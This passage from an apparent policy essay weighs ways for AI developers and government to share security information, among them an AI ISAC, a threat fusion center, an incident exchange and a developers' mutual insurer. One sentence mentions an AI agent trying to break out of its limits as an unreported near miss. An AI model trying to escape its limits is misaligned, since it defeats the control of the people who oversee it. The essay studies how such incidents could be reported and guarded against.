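The federal regulatory backstop is therefore probably stronger than a list of laws suggests. But it is a poor substitute for a known rule. A developer that fears an unpredictable order has good reason to keep officials happy, but it can't tell how well it must protect its weights to avoid one.

Geo News reported that the NSA was considering further measures: security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what paying customers can do with the models. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

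Critics doubt that secrecy will achieve much. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, who expects foreign AI companies to do the same research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

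A developer that loses control of its research after reporting a discovery may wait longer to report the next one. Lawyers for some utilities have advised caution with the electricity ISAC for a similar reason.

### Which predictions have held?

The prediction about outside attackers has held best. Rival developers signed a sharing agreement 20 months after founding the Forum, and they cooperate most readily on attacks by outsiders. Evidence that they use the agreement comes mainly from the Forum itself.

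Developers have also been slow to disclose their own weaknesses other than jailbreaks. They made their most embarrassing admissions when a victim, a government tester or a journalist was already involved.

Expensive protections clearly lagged in 2024, but the record is now more mixed. Anthropic's delay to its next model and the planned encryption upgrades both cost money. So far, the evidence for these measures comes mostly from the companies' own announcements, which outsiders can't easily check. Weak incentives may not be the only cause of the lag, since defending model weights against a capable state is a hard engineering problem that nobody could have solved in a year or two.

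The prediction about unreleased models was half wrong. At least three developers told the government about a dangerous new ability months before the public knew. There is much less evidence that developers share such information with each other. The Forum's agreement allows them to, but OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in encryption separately, and their joint statement describes reports to the government but none between the two companies.

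Having few firms did help, because the government could privately ask three companies for a pause, which would be impossible with 50,000 water systems. But it has not been enough to get developers to be open about break-ins or to show outsiders that their weights are safe.

### An AI ISAC and a fusion center

Several proposed bodies would try to fill these gaps. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. The ISAC would give the industry the regular channel to a lead agency that it now lacks.

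The strongest objection is that a channel doesn't give anyone a reason to use it. The food industry's first ISAC closed because nobody sent it any information. An AI ISAC would also compete with the voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for finding and fixing software flaws, which Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form in June 2026, according to CGTN (2026). Both seem better suited to helping hospitals and power companies than to stopping model theft.

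Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion center in July 2026, after the dispute over Mythos. Developers know what their models can do, while intelligence agencies know which hostile groups want to use them and how. In June the two sides had no shared set of facts or agreed procedure, so they improvised. Hersman was most worried about biology, where government and industry had no established way to share such information, unlike in cybersecurity.

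The center would mainly provide the kind of working relationship with government that banks and nuclear companies built over decades. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, among others, made a similar proposal, calling for a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

Trust is the biggest obstacle. Hersman acknowledged that it was low because the government's conduct had seemed punitive and arbitrary. Developers may hesitate to discuss a model's dangers with officials who could order them to withdraw it. The cryptography episode shows that developers will sometimes discuss such dangers anyway, but the NSA's possible new restrictions could make them regret it. A center could reduce the problem by keeping reports away from the officials who issue orders, although some electric utilities still distrust such a separation.

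### An exchange for failures and near misses

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would turn them into guidance, tests and detection rules for others. The draft principles would prevent any single vendor from controlling the exchange's findings (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

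This is the only one of the proposed bodies aimed at what developers are slowest to share. It would be an independent association where companies could admit failures without blame. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought near misses would be the most valuable reports. If an AI agent tries to break out of its limits and fails, nobody publishes the incident, but other companies running similar systems could learn from it.

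But companies could free ride by using the exchange's guidance while keeping their own failures secret. A promise of confidentiality makes reporting less risky but adds no penalty for staying silent. Members also can't easily tell who is holding back, because a near miss usually leaves no victim. A developer may worry more about leaks among more than 120 organisations than among the Forum's six members. The plan was still an open request for proposals in August, so its organisers could add a rule that rewards contributors.

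### Insurers as supervisors

Insurance could make developers pay for each other's failures, as it does for nuclear plant owners. Trout recommended that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, cover a few major companies against catastrophes. Under this arrangement, the threat would hurt the firms themselves, which was the trait that ranked highest among the older sectors.

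Suppose five developers share all their losses equally through a mutual insurer. A security measure at one of them would cost 10 and reduce expected losses by 30. That developer would save only 6, so it would not buy the measure on its own. The other four would save 24 between them, so they would have a strong reason to insist on it. The arrangement therefore works only if the insurer can inspect its members and charge more to those that fall short or refuse to cover them.

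The example also shows the danger of insurance, because an uninsured developer that had to pay for all the damage would have bought the measure without being prompted, to save 30. Insurance helps mainly when developers would not otherwise pay the full cost, for example because a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth.

The strongest objection is that developers are unlikely to set this up themselves. Trout thought it would take a government mandate, so the plan depends on the same political support as ordinary regulation. The mandate would also have to stop each developer from insuring itself through a company it owns. Insurers have a mixed record as supervisors even where cover is common. Some have underpriced their cover to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer would also have little reason to worry about a spy who steals a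 model only to study it, because nobody would file a claim.
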